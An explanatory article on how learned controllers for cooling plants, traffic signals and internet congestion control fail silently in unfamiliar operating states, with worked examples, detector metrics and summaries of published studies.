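# Silent failure of learned controllers in unfamiliar operating states

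## What silent failure in an unfamiliar state means

A learned controller is a control program that gets its decision rule from data or simulation, whereas an engineer writes an ordinary controller's rule by hand. The learned rule is usually a neural network, a long chain of additions and multiplications with adjustable coefficients. Researchers and companies have built learned controllers for traffic signals, for the rate at which computers send data over the internet, for data-center cooling and for power grids. An operating state is the condition of such a system at one moment, including its loads, temperatures and flows, the equipment in service and the weather. Each system passes through so many operating states that no training set contains them all.

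Silent failure happens when a learned controller meets a state unlike its training data and takes a harmful or clearly inferior action without raising an alarm, showing an error message or lowering any confidence figure it reports. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on AI accidents, warned that machine learning systems in changed conditions may "wrongly assume that their performance is good". One of its examples was a program that overloads a power grid because it incorrectly registers, with high confidence, a power shortage in one region.

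An unfamiliar state is technically called out-of-distribution, or OOD. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that the field has no agreed definition of the term. For a controller, a workable definition is a state unlike the training data in its inputs, in their combination, or in how the system responds to actions.

### The control loop, and why a network always returns an action

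*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In a cooling plant, the program might read the thermometers and flow meters every five minutes, compute a pump speed and a target water temperature, and send both to the equipment. The plant responds, the readings change, and the cycle starts again. The rule that determines the action from the readings is called the policy.

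In imitation learning, engineers produce a policy by recording what skilled operators did and fitting a network to copy them. In reinforcement learning (RL), they let the network try actions in a simulator, score the results with a number called the reward, and adjust the network's coefficients so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Offline RL uses stored records instead of new trials, and it tends to overrate actions that don't appear in those records.

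Whatever the training method, the trained network is arithmetic that turns any list of numbers of the right length into another list. A hand-written lookup table with no entry for 42 °C stops with an error that somebody notices, whereas a network still returns an output. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) makes the same contrast with programs that reason by explicit rules, which abstain when they lack a premise, while a network produces a confident output even from a blank or meaningless input. An engineer could add "I do not know" as another output, but would then need training examples of when to use it, and nobody will have thought to collect the cases that matter most.

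### A cooling plant at 42 °C

Take a small plant, with invented figures, whose records cover outdoor temperatures between 10 and 30 °C. Cooling demand is 200 kW at 10 °C. It rises by 20 kW per degree up to 20 °C and by 40 kW per degree after that. A network with two ReLU units can fit this exactly. (A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the commonest building block of modern networks; it outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) With T for the temperature, the fitted network is

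f(T) = 200 + 20 · max(0, T − 10) + 20 · max(0, T − 20)

The plant's chillers can deliver at most 900 kW. This limit doesn't appear in the records, because below 30 °C the chillers always delivered the full demand. A controller that uses f(T) to forecast what the plant will deliver is right on every day in the records.

| Outdoor temperature | Network's output | Plant's real delivery | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
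| 15 °C | 300 kW | 300 kW | 0 |
| 25 °C | 600 kW | 600 kW | 0 |
| 30 °C | 800 kW | 800 kW | 0 |
| 36 °C | 1,040 kW | 900 kW | 140 kW |
| 42 °C | 1,280 kW | 900 kW | 380 kW |

Above 30 °C the formula has no further bends, so it continues along its last slope. At 42 °C it forecasts 1,280 kW, which is 42% too high, and 380 kW of heat that the controller has counted as removed stays in the building. The 1,280 kW forecast looks exactly like the 600 kW one, with the same format, and arrives just as fast.

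Real networks have thousands of bends or more, but they behave in much the same way. The output of any ReLU network eventually becomes a straight line, because the network has a finite number of bends. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this tends to happen close to the data. They proved that, for two-layer networks under an idealized form of training, the output approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In their experiments, straight lines fitted to the outputs beyond the training range always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

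If the plant had spare chillers and demand kept rising by 40 kW per degree, the network's straight-line extrapolation would be correct at 42 °C. An unfamiliar state is therefore not a failure in itself, and an alarm that goes off in every unfamiliar state will also go off when the controller is working properly.

The type of unit affects how a network goes wrong. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with three types of unit to fit x² between −3 and 3. With GELU units, which are smooth and standard in many current networks, the network's output still ended in straight lines, and at x = 200 it was about 1,100 instead of 40,000. With sigmoid units, which have a maximum output, the network's output leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, though the largest value in training was 9. A sigmoid network would therefore flatten out in the cooling example too, and might even land near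 900 kW, but that level would come from its coefficients and be unrelated to the chillers.

Rocha and colleagues also describe an exception to the runaway slope, taken from earlier work. As inputs become less familiar, networks with many inputs often drift toward a constant output, roughly the single guess that would have done best on average in training. If the plant's records spread evenly over 10 to 30 °C, that guess is 450 kW, half of what the chillers actually deliver at 42 °C. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some respects the more dangerous error. An operator might question 1,280 kW but is less likely to question 450 kW, which is normal on a mild day.

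A controller's reported confidence can make silent failure worse by rising as conditions move away from its training data. Many controllers choose from a short list of actions and convert a score for each into a percentage. Suppose the score for "all chillers on" exceeds the score for "one chiller on" by 0.3 for every degree above 20 °C. The usual conversion then gives 82% confidence at 25 °C and 99.9% at 42 °C, where there are no data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a general version of this result. For almost any input to a ReLU classifier, under a very mild condition, multiplying the input by a large enough number pushes the confidence in one class arbitrarily close to 100%. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, which outdoor temperatures cannot, so it does not establish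 how overconfident a given plant controller will be. The effect also depends on the architecture, and the same paper shows that an older design, the radial basis function network, falls back to an even split between the classes far from its data.

### Three ways a state can be unfamiliar

The 42 °C day is unfamiliar because the temperature is outside the range in the records. This kind of unfamiliarity is easy to detect, since the program can compare each reading with the highest and lowest recorded values. It is also easy to overlook if engineers check only the specification. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the conditions a system is specified for from the conditions its training data cover, and the specified range is normally wider. If the specification allows temperatures up to 45 °C, then 42 °C counts as normal even if the records contain no day that hot.

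A range check does not catch new combinations of familiar values. Suppose the plant's servers were always busiest in hot weather, so that computing load and temperature rise together in the records. A network that uses only temperature and one that uses only computing load could then fit the records equally well. On a 10 °C day with midsummer computing load, the first returns 200 kW and the second 800 kW. Both inputs are within their usual ranges, and the records cannot be used to tell which network is right. Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in a controlled setting. Even when the true relation was linear, networks extrapolated badly if the training data held one input constant or covered only some directions.

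The hardest kind of unfamiliar state to notice is one in which the same action has a different effect. For example, a valve may clog so that the command "half open" passes only a third of the water it used to, while temperature, load and command all look normal. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose actuators slowly wear, making a learned model of its motion dangerously inaccurate, and Hodge and colleagues mention a change in tire friction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general case in terms of probability, where the distribution of inputs can stay the same while the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Readings from a single moment won't reveal such a change, so a person or program must compare what the action did with what it should have done.

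*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides changes more finely, by the component they affect, including the policy's own implementation. An example of a change to the implementation is coarser rounding of the numbers the program uses to pick an action. For most practical purposes, the three kinds above are enough because they call for different checks.

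### What does not count as silent failure

A crash can do great harm, but nobody mistakes it for normal operation. The program stops, a watchdog timer detects this, and a backup takes over.

Bad luck in a familiar state is different from silent failure. Suppose a controller runs one chiller on a 20 °C evening, as it has a thousand times, and the chiller's motor burns out. The action was reasonable given everything anyone could have known, and training on more evenings would not have changed it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Sinha and colleagues note that a model can also do badly on rare inputs from an unchanged distribution because its finite training set held too few of them. If the action was wrong because the state was rare, the case counts as silent failure.

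Silent failure in an unfamiliar state differs from failure caused by a wrong objective. A controller rewarded only for saving electricity would let the server rooms overheat even on ordinary days, because overheating does not lower its reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments, separates the two problems by giving each environment a hidden measure of what the designers really want. If the reward differs from that measure, the problem is one of specification, and if they match but the program still does badly, it is one of robustness. Silent failure in an unfamiliar state is a robustness problem, because the controller at 42 °C does badly even by its own reward. The remedies also differ, since a better reward would not make up for the plant's missing hot days.

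### Two kinds of uncertainty

At 25 °C, the demand for cooling might vary by 40 kW from one day to the next, depending on whether someone props a door open. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or randomness in the system itself. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines it as randomness that more data would not reduce, given the chosen model. At 42 °C, the plant will deliver a definite amount of cooling, but nobody has recorded how much. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and, by the standard definition, can be reduced with more data.

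The standard definition can mislead because whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case where every training example comes from one region, the question concerns another, and the first region contains no trace of the fact that decides the answer. A million more examples from the first region would not reduce the uncertainty, but a single example from the second would remove it. The cooling plant is similar. Ten more mild summers would add tens of thousands of records but no information about the 900 kW limit, which one hot afternoon would reveal.

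Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble: they train several networks separately on the same task and measure how much the outputs differ. Low disagreement is weak evidence of safety, at least far from the training data, because the networks can agree and all be wrong. When Rocha and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks on a simple curved function and tested them beyond the training range, the disagreement among the networks was only 9% of their actual error, because they had all continued in straight lines in the same direction. Young proves that under some forms of training, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same.

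### How to score an alarm

A novelty detector is a program that scores how strange each state is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Research on these detectors mostly uses two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of normal cases that set off the alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the abnormal ones.

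Suppose four normal hours score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three abnormal hours score 4, 7 and 8. The abnormal hour has the higher score in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal hour, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. To catch at least 95% of the three abnormal hours, the detector must catch all three, which puts the threshold at 4. The normal hour with score 6 then also triggers an alarm, so the FPR95 is one in four, or 25%. At that rate, a controller that decides every five minutes, or 288 times a day, would give an operator 72 false alarms daily, even with an AUROC of 0.92.

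Published FPR95 figures can't always be compared directly, because papers define the measure differently. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) uses the definition above. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reverses this definition and reports the share of abnormal cases the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the normal ones. The detector in the small example would have an FPR95 of 25% under the first definition and 33% under the second. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that both definitions are widely used and that some papers don't state which one they use.

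More seriously, they also object that researchers commonly set the threshold separately for each kind of abnormal data in the test. This is impossible in real use, where nobody knows what kind of abnormal data will come next. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues fixed one threshold for an image detector that gave 5% false alarms on normal images. The detector missed 4% of the abnormal images from one collection and 51% from another. AUROC and FPR95 also don't measure how quickly an alarm comes, and for a controller it matters a good deal whether that takes ten seconds or an hour.

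### Why a control loop is harder than a photograph

Most research on OOD detection concerns image classifiers. If a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the error doesn't affect the next photograph. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) stresses that a controller lacks this protection because each action helps produce the next input. At 42 °C, the cooling controller counts on 1,280 kW and leaves the reserve pumps off. The rooms warm up, and soon the water returning to the chillers is hotter than any in the records, which makes two readings unfamiliar instead of one.

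The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the same drift in programs that copy an expert. A small error takes the program to a state the expert rarely visited, where it copies less accurately, so its next error is larger. If each step enlarged the error by a fifth, an error of 1% would grow to about 80% in 24 steps.

Feedback can also correct errors, as it does in a thermostat. But a copied policy can stray far even in a stable system, where disturbances die out on their own. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They constructed stable systems in which any smooth, non-random policy learned only from an expert's records makes larger errors in operation than on those records, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof relies on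 two different systems, both consistent with the same records, where acting well in one destabilizes the other. In their simulations, doing nothing did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end. This is a worst case. The compounding stays limited if the expert's records are varied enough, and some more elaborate policies avoid much of it. Still, the result shows that a small training error does not guarantee a small operating error.

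Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, measures that gap. The study simulated a single springy joint, as in a wearable robot, with a stiffness term that grows with the cube of the displacement. During training the joint moved by only about 0.3 radians, where the cubic term is roughly 1% of the linear one and is lost in the noise. The network's mean squared error on these data was 0.0001. Lippi then froze the network and commanded large motions. The joint's motion diverged in 64 of 100 runs, which could not have been predicted from the training error. In the 36 stable runs, the network reduced the mean squared tracking error to 0.12, from 0.20 for the simple controller alone, so those runs by themselves would have given no reason to switch it off. The experiment does not isolate the effect of feedback, since the command for large motions came from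 outside the loop and would have taken the joint beyond its training range regardless.

Feedback also weakens safety checks based on past records. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a study of whether power grids can survive the loss of any one component, notes that a learned controller moves the grid away from the operating points that human operators chose. A safety estimate tuned on those earlier points can become invalid as soon as the controller is deployed.

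### The questions for each case

Whether there was a signal, whether it came early enough, and whether someone could act on it are separate questions, and the answers differ even within the one imaginary plant. On the 42 °C day, the signal is easy to get by comparing the temperature with the highest on record. The weather forecast makes this possible a day ahead, which gives the staff time to hire a portable chiller or move computing work to another site.

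The clogged valve can't be detected until the controller has acted. The fault then shows up in the residual, the difference between what a model predicts and what the sensors report, but it takes some time to stand out from ordinary noise. The detection delay is the time from the start of the fault to the first alarm. The warning lead time is the time from that alarm to the harm, or to the last moment when action would still help. If the rooms overheat 20 minutes after the valve clogs and the detector needs 15 minutes, the operator has five minutes to act. That may be enough if pressing a button hands control to a fallback controller, a simpler program that the staff trust, but not if the operator has to telephone somebody first.

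## Traffic signals trained on one demand pattern and run on another

Most traffic signals follow rules that an engineer wrote. A fixed-time signal repeats a timetable based on past traffic counts. An actuated signal, the common kind today, uses vehicle detectors to hold a green while cars keep arriving, up to a maximum time. A learned controller uses a trained neural network instead. Traffic changes with the hour, weekday and season, so a learned controller will routinely face demand unlike its training data. Researchers can easily reproduce this mismatch in a simulator.

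### One intersection, two training programs

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) simulated a single four-way intersection in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. The main street runs east–west, with two through lanes and a left-turn lane in each direction, and the cross street has one lane of each kind in each direction. The controller's input is 18 numbers: the vehicle count in each of the ten lanes and the number of seconds each of the eight signal phases has been green. A phase here is a movement with its own green, such as the eastbound left turn. The controller's action is to choose the next two phases from eight pairs that can run together without conflict. The reward is the negative of the total delay of all vehicles on the approaches, in seconds, divided by 300, so three cars that have lost 30, 60 and 90 seconds give a reward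 of −0.6.

The researchers described demand with origin–destination patterns, tables of how many vehicles per hour travel from each approach to each exit. They trained two copies of the controller for 5,000 simulated hours each, Model I on pattern A only, with some randomness in vehicle arrival times, and Model II on patterns A, B and C. They then tested both on pattern A and on three patterns that neither had been trained on, D, E and F. For comparison, they used an actuated signal with timings reoptimized for every test pattern, which is a stronger baseline than the fixed timetable used in many studies of this kind.

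On pattern A, both models reduced average delay on all eight movements, by 11% to 32% compared with the actuated signal, and Model II's broader training barely reduced its performance. On pattern D, Model I did worse than the actuated signal on the eastbound through and left-turn movements. Model II did better than the actuated signal on most movements, including those two, but slightly worse on the northbound and southbound left turns, which carry only 60 cars an hour. Model II's small loss follows from its reward, since a controller that minimizes total delay will make a few cars wait if that reduces delay for many others. This trade-off doesn't explain Model I's result, which was poor even by its own reward, because the eastbound streams are among the heaviest under pattern D.

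Nothing in either controller marked pattern D as unfamiliar. The network outputs a probability for each of the eight phase pairs, and these add up to 100% whatever the traffic. A filter blocks any phase pair the signal cannot currently switch to legally, but the choices that lengthened the eastbound queues were all legal. The input also provides little evidence of which pattern is present. Ten cars could be in the eastbound left-turn lane under A or D. The patterns differ in how many more will arrive in the next few minutes, and the controller keeps no record of past counts that would help distinguish them. An engineer watching the street would see a long queue on a busy day. Only a simulator, which can run the same traffic again with an actuated signal, can show that the queue would have been shorter.

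### How far apart two demand patterns are

To put a number on how unfamiliar each pattern was, Kwesiga and colleagues used the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which comes from research on image quality. It compares two origin–destination tables as if they were small pictures. In its usual form, without two small constants that prevent division by zero, the index is

SSIM = [2 · m₁ · m₂ / (m₁² + m₂²)] × [2 · c / (v₁ + v₂)]

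Here m₁ and m₂ are the average flows in the two tables, v₁ and v₂ are the variances of those flows, and c is the covariance between the two tables' flows, which is high when the same entries are large in both. Identical tables score 1, so 1 − SSIM measures dissimilarity.

In an invented example, an intersection has four flows of 600, 200, 100 and 100 vehicles per hour. If every flow rises by 30%, the dissimilarity is about 0.07. If the first two flows swap values, the total stays the same but the heaviest flow comes from a different direction, and the dissimilarity is 0.94. The measure therefore depends much more on where the traffic comes from than on how much there is.

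| Unseen pattern | Dissimilarity to A (Model I's only pattern) | Dissimilarity to the nearest of A, B and C (Model II's patterns) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 (B) | Model I worse than the actuated signal eastbound; Model II better than it on most movements |
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 (C) | Both models better than the actuated signal on most movements |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 (B and C) | Model II ahead of Model I on the busier movements |

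No two patterns in the study are farther apart than A and D, but D is only 0.349 from B. Model II therefore had to generalize a little over half as far as Model I. Model II may have done better because its training was more varied, or only because it included B, which happens to be close to D. Training a third model on B alone would have helped to separate the two explanations. The three unseen patterns are also fewer than three independent tests, since D and F are only 0.103 apart and E is close to both A and C. The experiment supports the claim that training on three patterns was enough for new ones up to about 0.35 away, at one intersection, with traffic between half of capacity and slightly above it. This result is useful for a city that knows roughly which patterns to expect.

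### Weekends and rush hours

In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Alsaqabi (2026) trained a signal controller on weekday traffic and ran it unchanged on Friday and Saturday, the Kuwaiti weekend, when there are fewer commuters and traffic peaks at different hours. The study simulated a real intersection on Kuwait's Second Ring Road, with demand taken from sensors under the pavement. The controller chose only how long each green lasted, between 15 and 60 seconds, in a fixed order. A separate test kept the weekday pattern but scaled all traffic up or down by 15%.

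| Demand | Learned controller | Actuated signal | Fixed-time signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, as in training | 27.2 s | 41.5 s | 50.7 s |
| Weekday, 15% less traffic | 26.3 s | 35.8 s | 43.3 s |
| Weekday, 15% more traffic | 29.4 s | 46.8 s | 52.1 s |
| Friday | 25.9 s | 34.7 s | 44.5 s |
| Saturday | 26.6 s | 40.2 s | 48.6 s |

These average delays per vehicle are about as good as transfer results get. But the actuated signal, a simple formula that lengthens the green in proportion to the queue, was a weaker baseline than Kwesiga's, and the weekend peaks were lower than the weekday ones. The limits of 15 and 60 seconds alone don't explain why the weekday policy did no damage. When Alsaqabi removed both congestion penalties from the reward and retrained, the new controller caused 76.6 seconds of delay within the same limits, over 50% more than the fixed timetable. Alsaqabi had no data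 to test the controller during incidents, sensor failures, bad weather or special events.

Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, got less reassuring results with MetaLight, a meta-learned controller, meaning one trained to adapt to a new place after a few updates on data from there. They trained it on 25 demand scenarios for one simulated intersection and adapted it to five new ones. Three of these spread the traffic differently over the movements, and the other two had 30% more traffic. MetaLight's travel times were 4% to 22% longer than those of a network trained from scratch for each scenario. An ordinary network trained for the first scenario and run unchanged on the others had travel times up to 66% longer than the retrained network's, at 245 seconds against 147. In another scenario,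 though, it had the shortest travel time of the three, at 83 seconds against 85 for the retrained network.

Taschin and colleagues measured the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each movement, they multiplied its share of the training traffic by the logarithm of the ratio of its training share to its test share, then added up the results. MetaLight handled divergences up to about 0.12 and performed worst at 0.209. Because the formula uses only shares, a 30% rise in every flow leaves the divergence unchanged, so an alarm based on it would miss a general surge.

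They also used real counts from an intersection in Orem, Utah. A network trained on the morning peak and run unchanged in the evening peak averaged 102 seconds, against 87 for one retrained on evening traffic. A network trained on midday traffic did better in the evening than the retrained one, averaging 85 seconds against 89. The midday network may have done better than the morning one because one of the eight movements carries about a quarter of the traffic in the evening and more than a fifth at midday, but only a twentieth in the morning. As with Kwesiga's pattern B, performance seems to have depended on whether the training data included something close to the new demand.

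MetaLight adapts in about two minutes, whereas retraining takes two hours. But a person or program must first detect that the traffic has changed. Taschin and colleagues name two routes to safe deployment. One is to detect the change and switch to another type of policy, and the other is to use a controller that doesn't degrade much when traffic changes.

### Other road networks

A controller moved to another intersection may not even run. If the new junction has six lanes instead of ten, the list of inputs has the wrong length and the program stops with an error. Engineers can pad the list with blanks, but Braun (2026), in *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks*, points out that "phase 2" would still mean different things at three-way and four-way junctions. *HALight* (2026) avoids the mismatch by giving every intersection its own network, but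 these networks can't be reused elsewhere.

Braun's solution is a graph neural network, which applies the same calculation to every part of a map, however many parts there are. It scores each movement through a junction, and ordinary code adds up the scores for each legal phase. If the two movements in one phase score 1.2 and 0.7, and the two in another score 0.6 and −0.4, the phase totals are 1.9 and 0.2, and the first phase is more likely to turn green. The same network can then run at any junction, but a misplaced controller no longer triggers the error message that used to stop it, so it can fail silently.

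In Braun's experiments, a controller trained on small street grids was tested on a larger one, where it completed 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points more trips than max-pressure, a widely used hand-written rule that gives green where the upstream queue most exceeds the downstream queue. When Braun removed half or three-quarters of the signals from the grid, the controller kept running normally but fell behind max-pressure. Results also varied across five German cities. The controller beat every conventional rule in Stuttgart, which it had never trained on, but lost to a simple longest-queue rule in Mannheim, one of its training cities. The comparison somewhat favors the learned controller because it made a decision every five seconds, while the rules made one every ten.

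Some learned controllers lose little performance when transferred. In *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a controller trained in the Chinese city of Qinzhou ran unchanged on a simulation of 28 intersections in Lianyungang, and average delay was only 2.4% higher than with a controller trained there. *SelectLight* (2026) doubled the demand and found that its controller performed about 10% worse than if it had been trained on the doubled demand, compared with 26% and 67% for two other learned controllers. Both designs retain a conventional method. The first learns how to combine the terms of a max-pressure rule, and the second chooses among signal plans drawn up by a conventional planner. Giving the learned part less to decide probably limits how much it can get wrong. *CROSS* (2026) is consistent with this.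 On unseen real-world data, plain max-pressure did best, and the paper's own learned controller narrowed the gap but did not close it.

*Enhancing Traffic Signal Control through Model-based Reinforcement Learning and Policy Reuse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that keeps a library of controllers from earlier places, each with a model that predicts the next traffic readings. In a new network, the program checks which model predicts best and favors its controller as a guide while a new one trains. After three rounds of training on a New York network of 196 intersections, the average trip took 1,189 seconds, against 1,270 for the next-best method. The prediction error could also trigger an alarm, but the program uses it only to rank the controllers, so it still picks one when all the models predict badly.

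### Crashes, closures and dead detectors

When a crash blocks a lane, a green light for that lane moves no traffic. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, built a simulator in which incidents block lanes at random, drivers slow down to pass and some take another route. On a grid of 16 intersections without incidents, a learned controller called IDQN averaged 146 seconds per trip, about the same as a simple rule that gives green to the direction with the most approaching cars. With incidents, IDQN's average rose to 192 seconds and the simple rule's to 161, even though IDQN had trained with incidents for this test. In many other tests with incidents, controllers trained without them performed better than controllers trained with them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the controllers trained with incidents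 were fitted too closely to the particular crashes in training. They conclude that current methods are not ready for reliable use on real streets.

*Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, shows how uneven this kind of failure can be. IDQN, this time trained without incidents, beat max-pressure by 10 to 15 seconds per trip in three of five incident scenarios on a grid. An engineer who had tested only those three would have had good reason to install it. In the most severe scenario, however, trips took 573 seconds under IDQN, compared with 282 under max-pressure and 349 under a fixed timetable.

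It is still unclear whether training on incidents helps. The researchers trained five learned controllers with and without incidents, and kept the version of each that did better in the evaluation. The version trained without incidents did better for four of the five controllers on the grid, but for only one on a network from the German city of Ingolstadt. Each version was trained only once, so luck may explain part of the difference.

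A learned planner did best in every scenario and needed 208 seconds in the severe one. It predicts how queues would respond to different signal plans and chooses the plan with the best predicted result. It was also told the location of every incident immediately, which real detectors could not do, but withholding this information added only about two seconds per trip on the grid.

Max-pressure, a seemingly natural fallback controller, can also fail. In the 2025 study, trips on the Ingolstadt network without any incidents averaged 551 seconds under max-pressure, compared with 295 under a fixed timetable and 327 when phases were chosen at random. Short turning lanes explain part of its weakness there, according to the 2026 study. Queues extend beyond the detectors' range, so the cars at the back are missing from the max-pressure calculation. A city would have to test its fallback on its own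 streets as carefully as it tests the learned controller.

Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, tested how equipment faults and weather affect learned signal controllers. They trained controllers in one simulated environment and ran them in a second that represented the real street, with noisy counts, detectors that stayed dead for the whole run, driving behavior typical of rain or snow, or a lag between the command and the light. Performance fell under every type of change, and it fell most with the lag. Among the sensor faults, dead detectors reduced performance the least. The more successful of the 18 remedies generally estimated what had changed, such as the true count behind a noisy sensor. With dead detectors, even the best remedy sometimes did worse than leaving the controller alone.

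A dead detector is easy to flag because a busy lane with no recorded cars for an hour is suspicious. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) mention a 2024 design by Jiang and colleagues that uses such a check, switching from the learned controller to a fixed cycle when the quality of the readings drops.

*ReasonLight* (2026), by Pang, Wang and colleagues, adds another kind of check, using cameras. A large pretrained model compares camera images with the phase that the learned controller proposes, and keeps or changes it. The researchers tested this on emergency vehicles and temporary traffic restrictions, neither of which appeared in the controller's training. It cut the waiting time of emergency vehicles by up to 88.7% and left that of ordinary traffic about the same. An ambulance is easy to see on camera even though it adds only one to a lane count, whereas a demand shift like pattern D has no such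 visible sign.

In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues described learned signal control as largely undeployed, but a related system has run on a public road. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 learned controllers that were put in charge of the variable speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, in March 2024. The controllers made about 35 million decisions in six months. They cut the delay in responding to unexpected congestion by 75%, and the crash rate was 26% lower in preliminary data. These figures are totals and averages over the whole period, so a few bad hours in unfamiliar conditions would hardly change them.

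## Learned congestion control on unfamiliar internet paths

When a computer sends data over the internet, its congestion control software decides how fast to send. The software may adjust this rate a hundred times a second, with no direct information about the capacity of the path or the other computers using it. Paths range from a short cable between two server racks to a satellite link, so a learned controller will regularly run on paths unlike those it trained on.

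### What a sender can measure

The receiver sends back a short acknowledgment for each packet. The sender uses these acknowledgments to calculate delay (the time from sending a packet until its acknowledgment arrives), loss (the share of packets that are never acknowledged) and throughput (packets delivered per second). The controller then sets either the sending rate or the congestion window, which is the largest number of packets that may be on their way at once.

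Suppose a path carries 1,000 packets per second, and an acknowledgment takes 50 ms to return when no packets are waiting. A window of 50 packets keeps the path exactly full. With a window of 80, throughput is still 1,000 packets per second, but 30 packets wait in a queue and the delay rises to 80 ms. If the queue has room for only 20, the path drops the other 10.

Delay and loss can have other causes. A weak radio signal loses packets even on an empty path, and the sender can't tell these losses from those caused by a full queue. Cubic, the default algorithm in Linux, slows down after any loss. Jay, Rotman and colleagues showed in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (2019) that it therefore could not fill a 30 Mbps link that lost 1% of its packets at random. A learned controller can do better if it uses recent history, because slowing down reduces loss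 from a full queue but has no effect on random loss.

### Aurora and Orca

Jay and colleagues built Aurora, an early RL controller that sets the sending rate directly. It divides time into short intervals and computes three numbers for each: how fast the delay is rising, the ratio of the current delay to the lowest one on that connection, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. A small network turns the numbers from the last few intervals into an output a, which changes the rate as follows:

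new rate = old rate × (1 + 0.025a) if a is zero or positive

new rate = old rate ÷ (1 − 0.025a) if a is negative

An output of 2 raises a sending rate of 100 packets per second to 105, and an output of −2 then brings it back to 100. The reward is 10 times the throughput, minus 1,000 times the delay in seconds, minus 2,000 times the share of packets lost.

Aurora trained on simulated links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps with delays of 50 to 500 ms. In tests it used nearly the full capacity of links up to 128 Mbps, more than 20 times its training maximum. This is probably because its three inputs are all ratios or rates of change, so a fast link can produce the same values as a slow one. But Aurora did poorly at a delay of 1 ms. The test setup processed real packets, which added about 1 ms of noise that the simulator had left out. That noise changes the delay ratio by about 2% on a 50 ms path but can double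 it on a 1 ms path, just as a long queue would. A test engineer who ranked these links by how far they lay outside the training range could easily have misjudged which one Aurora would handle poorly.

As a safeguard, Jay and colleagues suggested using a novelty detector to switch to a standard protocol when the network differs greatly from the training conditions, but they did not build one. Two years later, *DeepCC* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) described designers as having to choose between controllers trained in advance, which could fail on unfamiliar networks, and controllers that learned as they ran, which performed acceptably but took too long to settle.

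Orca keeps a conventional algorithm, Cubic, at its core. Cubic adjusts the window after every acknowledgment, and at regular intervals a neural network multiplies that window by 2^(2a), where a lies between −1 and 1, so the network can cut the window to a quarter or enlarge it fourfold. Traffic-signal designs that retained a conventional method lost little when they moved to new places, but a fourfold change in the window is large enough to do harm. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) reports a run in which the queues were short and Cubic raised its window above 100 to use the spare capacity. Orca's network repeatedly cut the window to below 50, and the sending rate stayed low for a long time.

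In another test, Yang and colleagues added random noise of at most 5% to Orca's delay reading. Noise of that size can occur in practice, for instance when acknowledgments arrive late. Orca then kept its window small even when the noisy reading indicated short queues, and left much of the link idle. They attribute both failures to inputs absent from Orca's training.

The remedy, later renamed Canopy, retrains Orca with a formal check inside the training loop. The check computes bounds on every window the network could set across a range of possible delay readings, then compares them with a rule, such as "noise of up to 5% may change the window by at most 1%". If the bounds satisfy the rule, the result is a certificate, a proof that the rule holds for every reading in the range. If they don't, training penalizes the network according to how far the bounds exceed what the rule allows.

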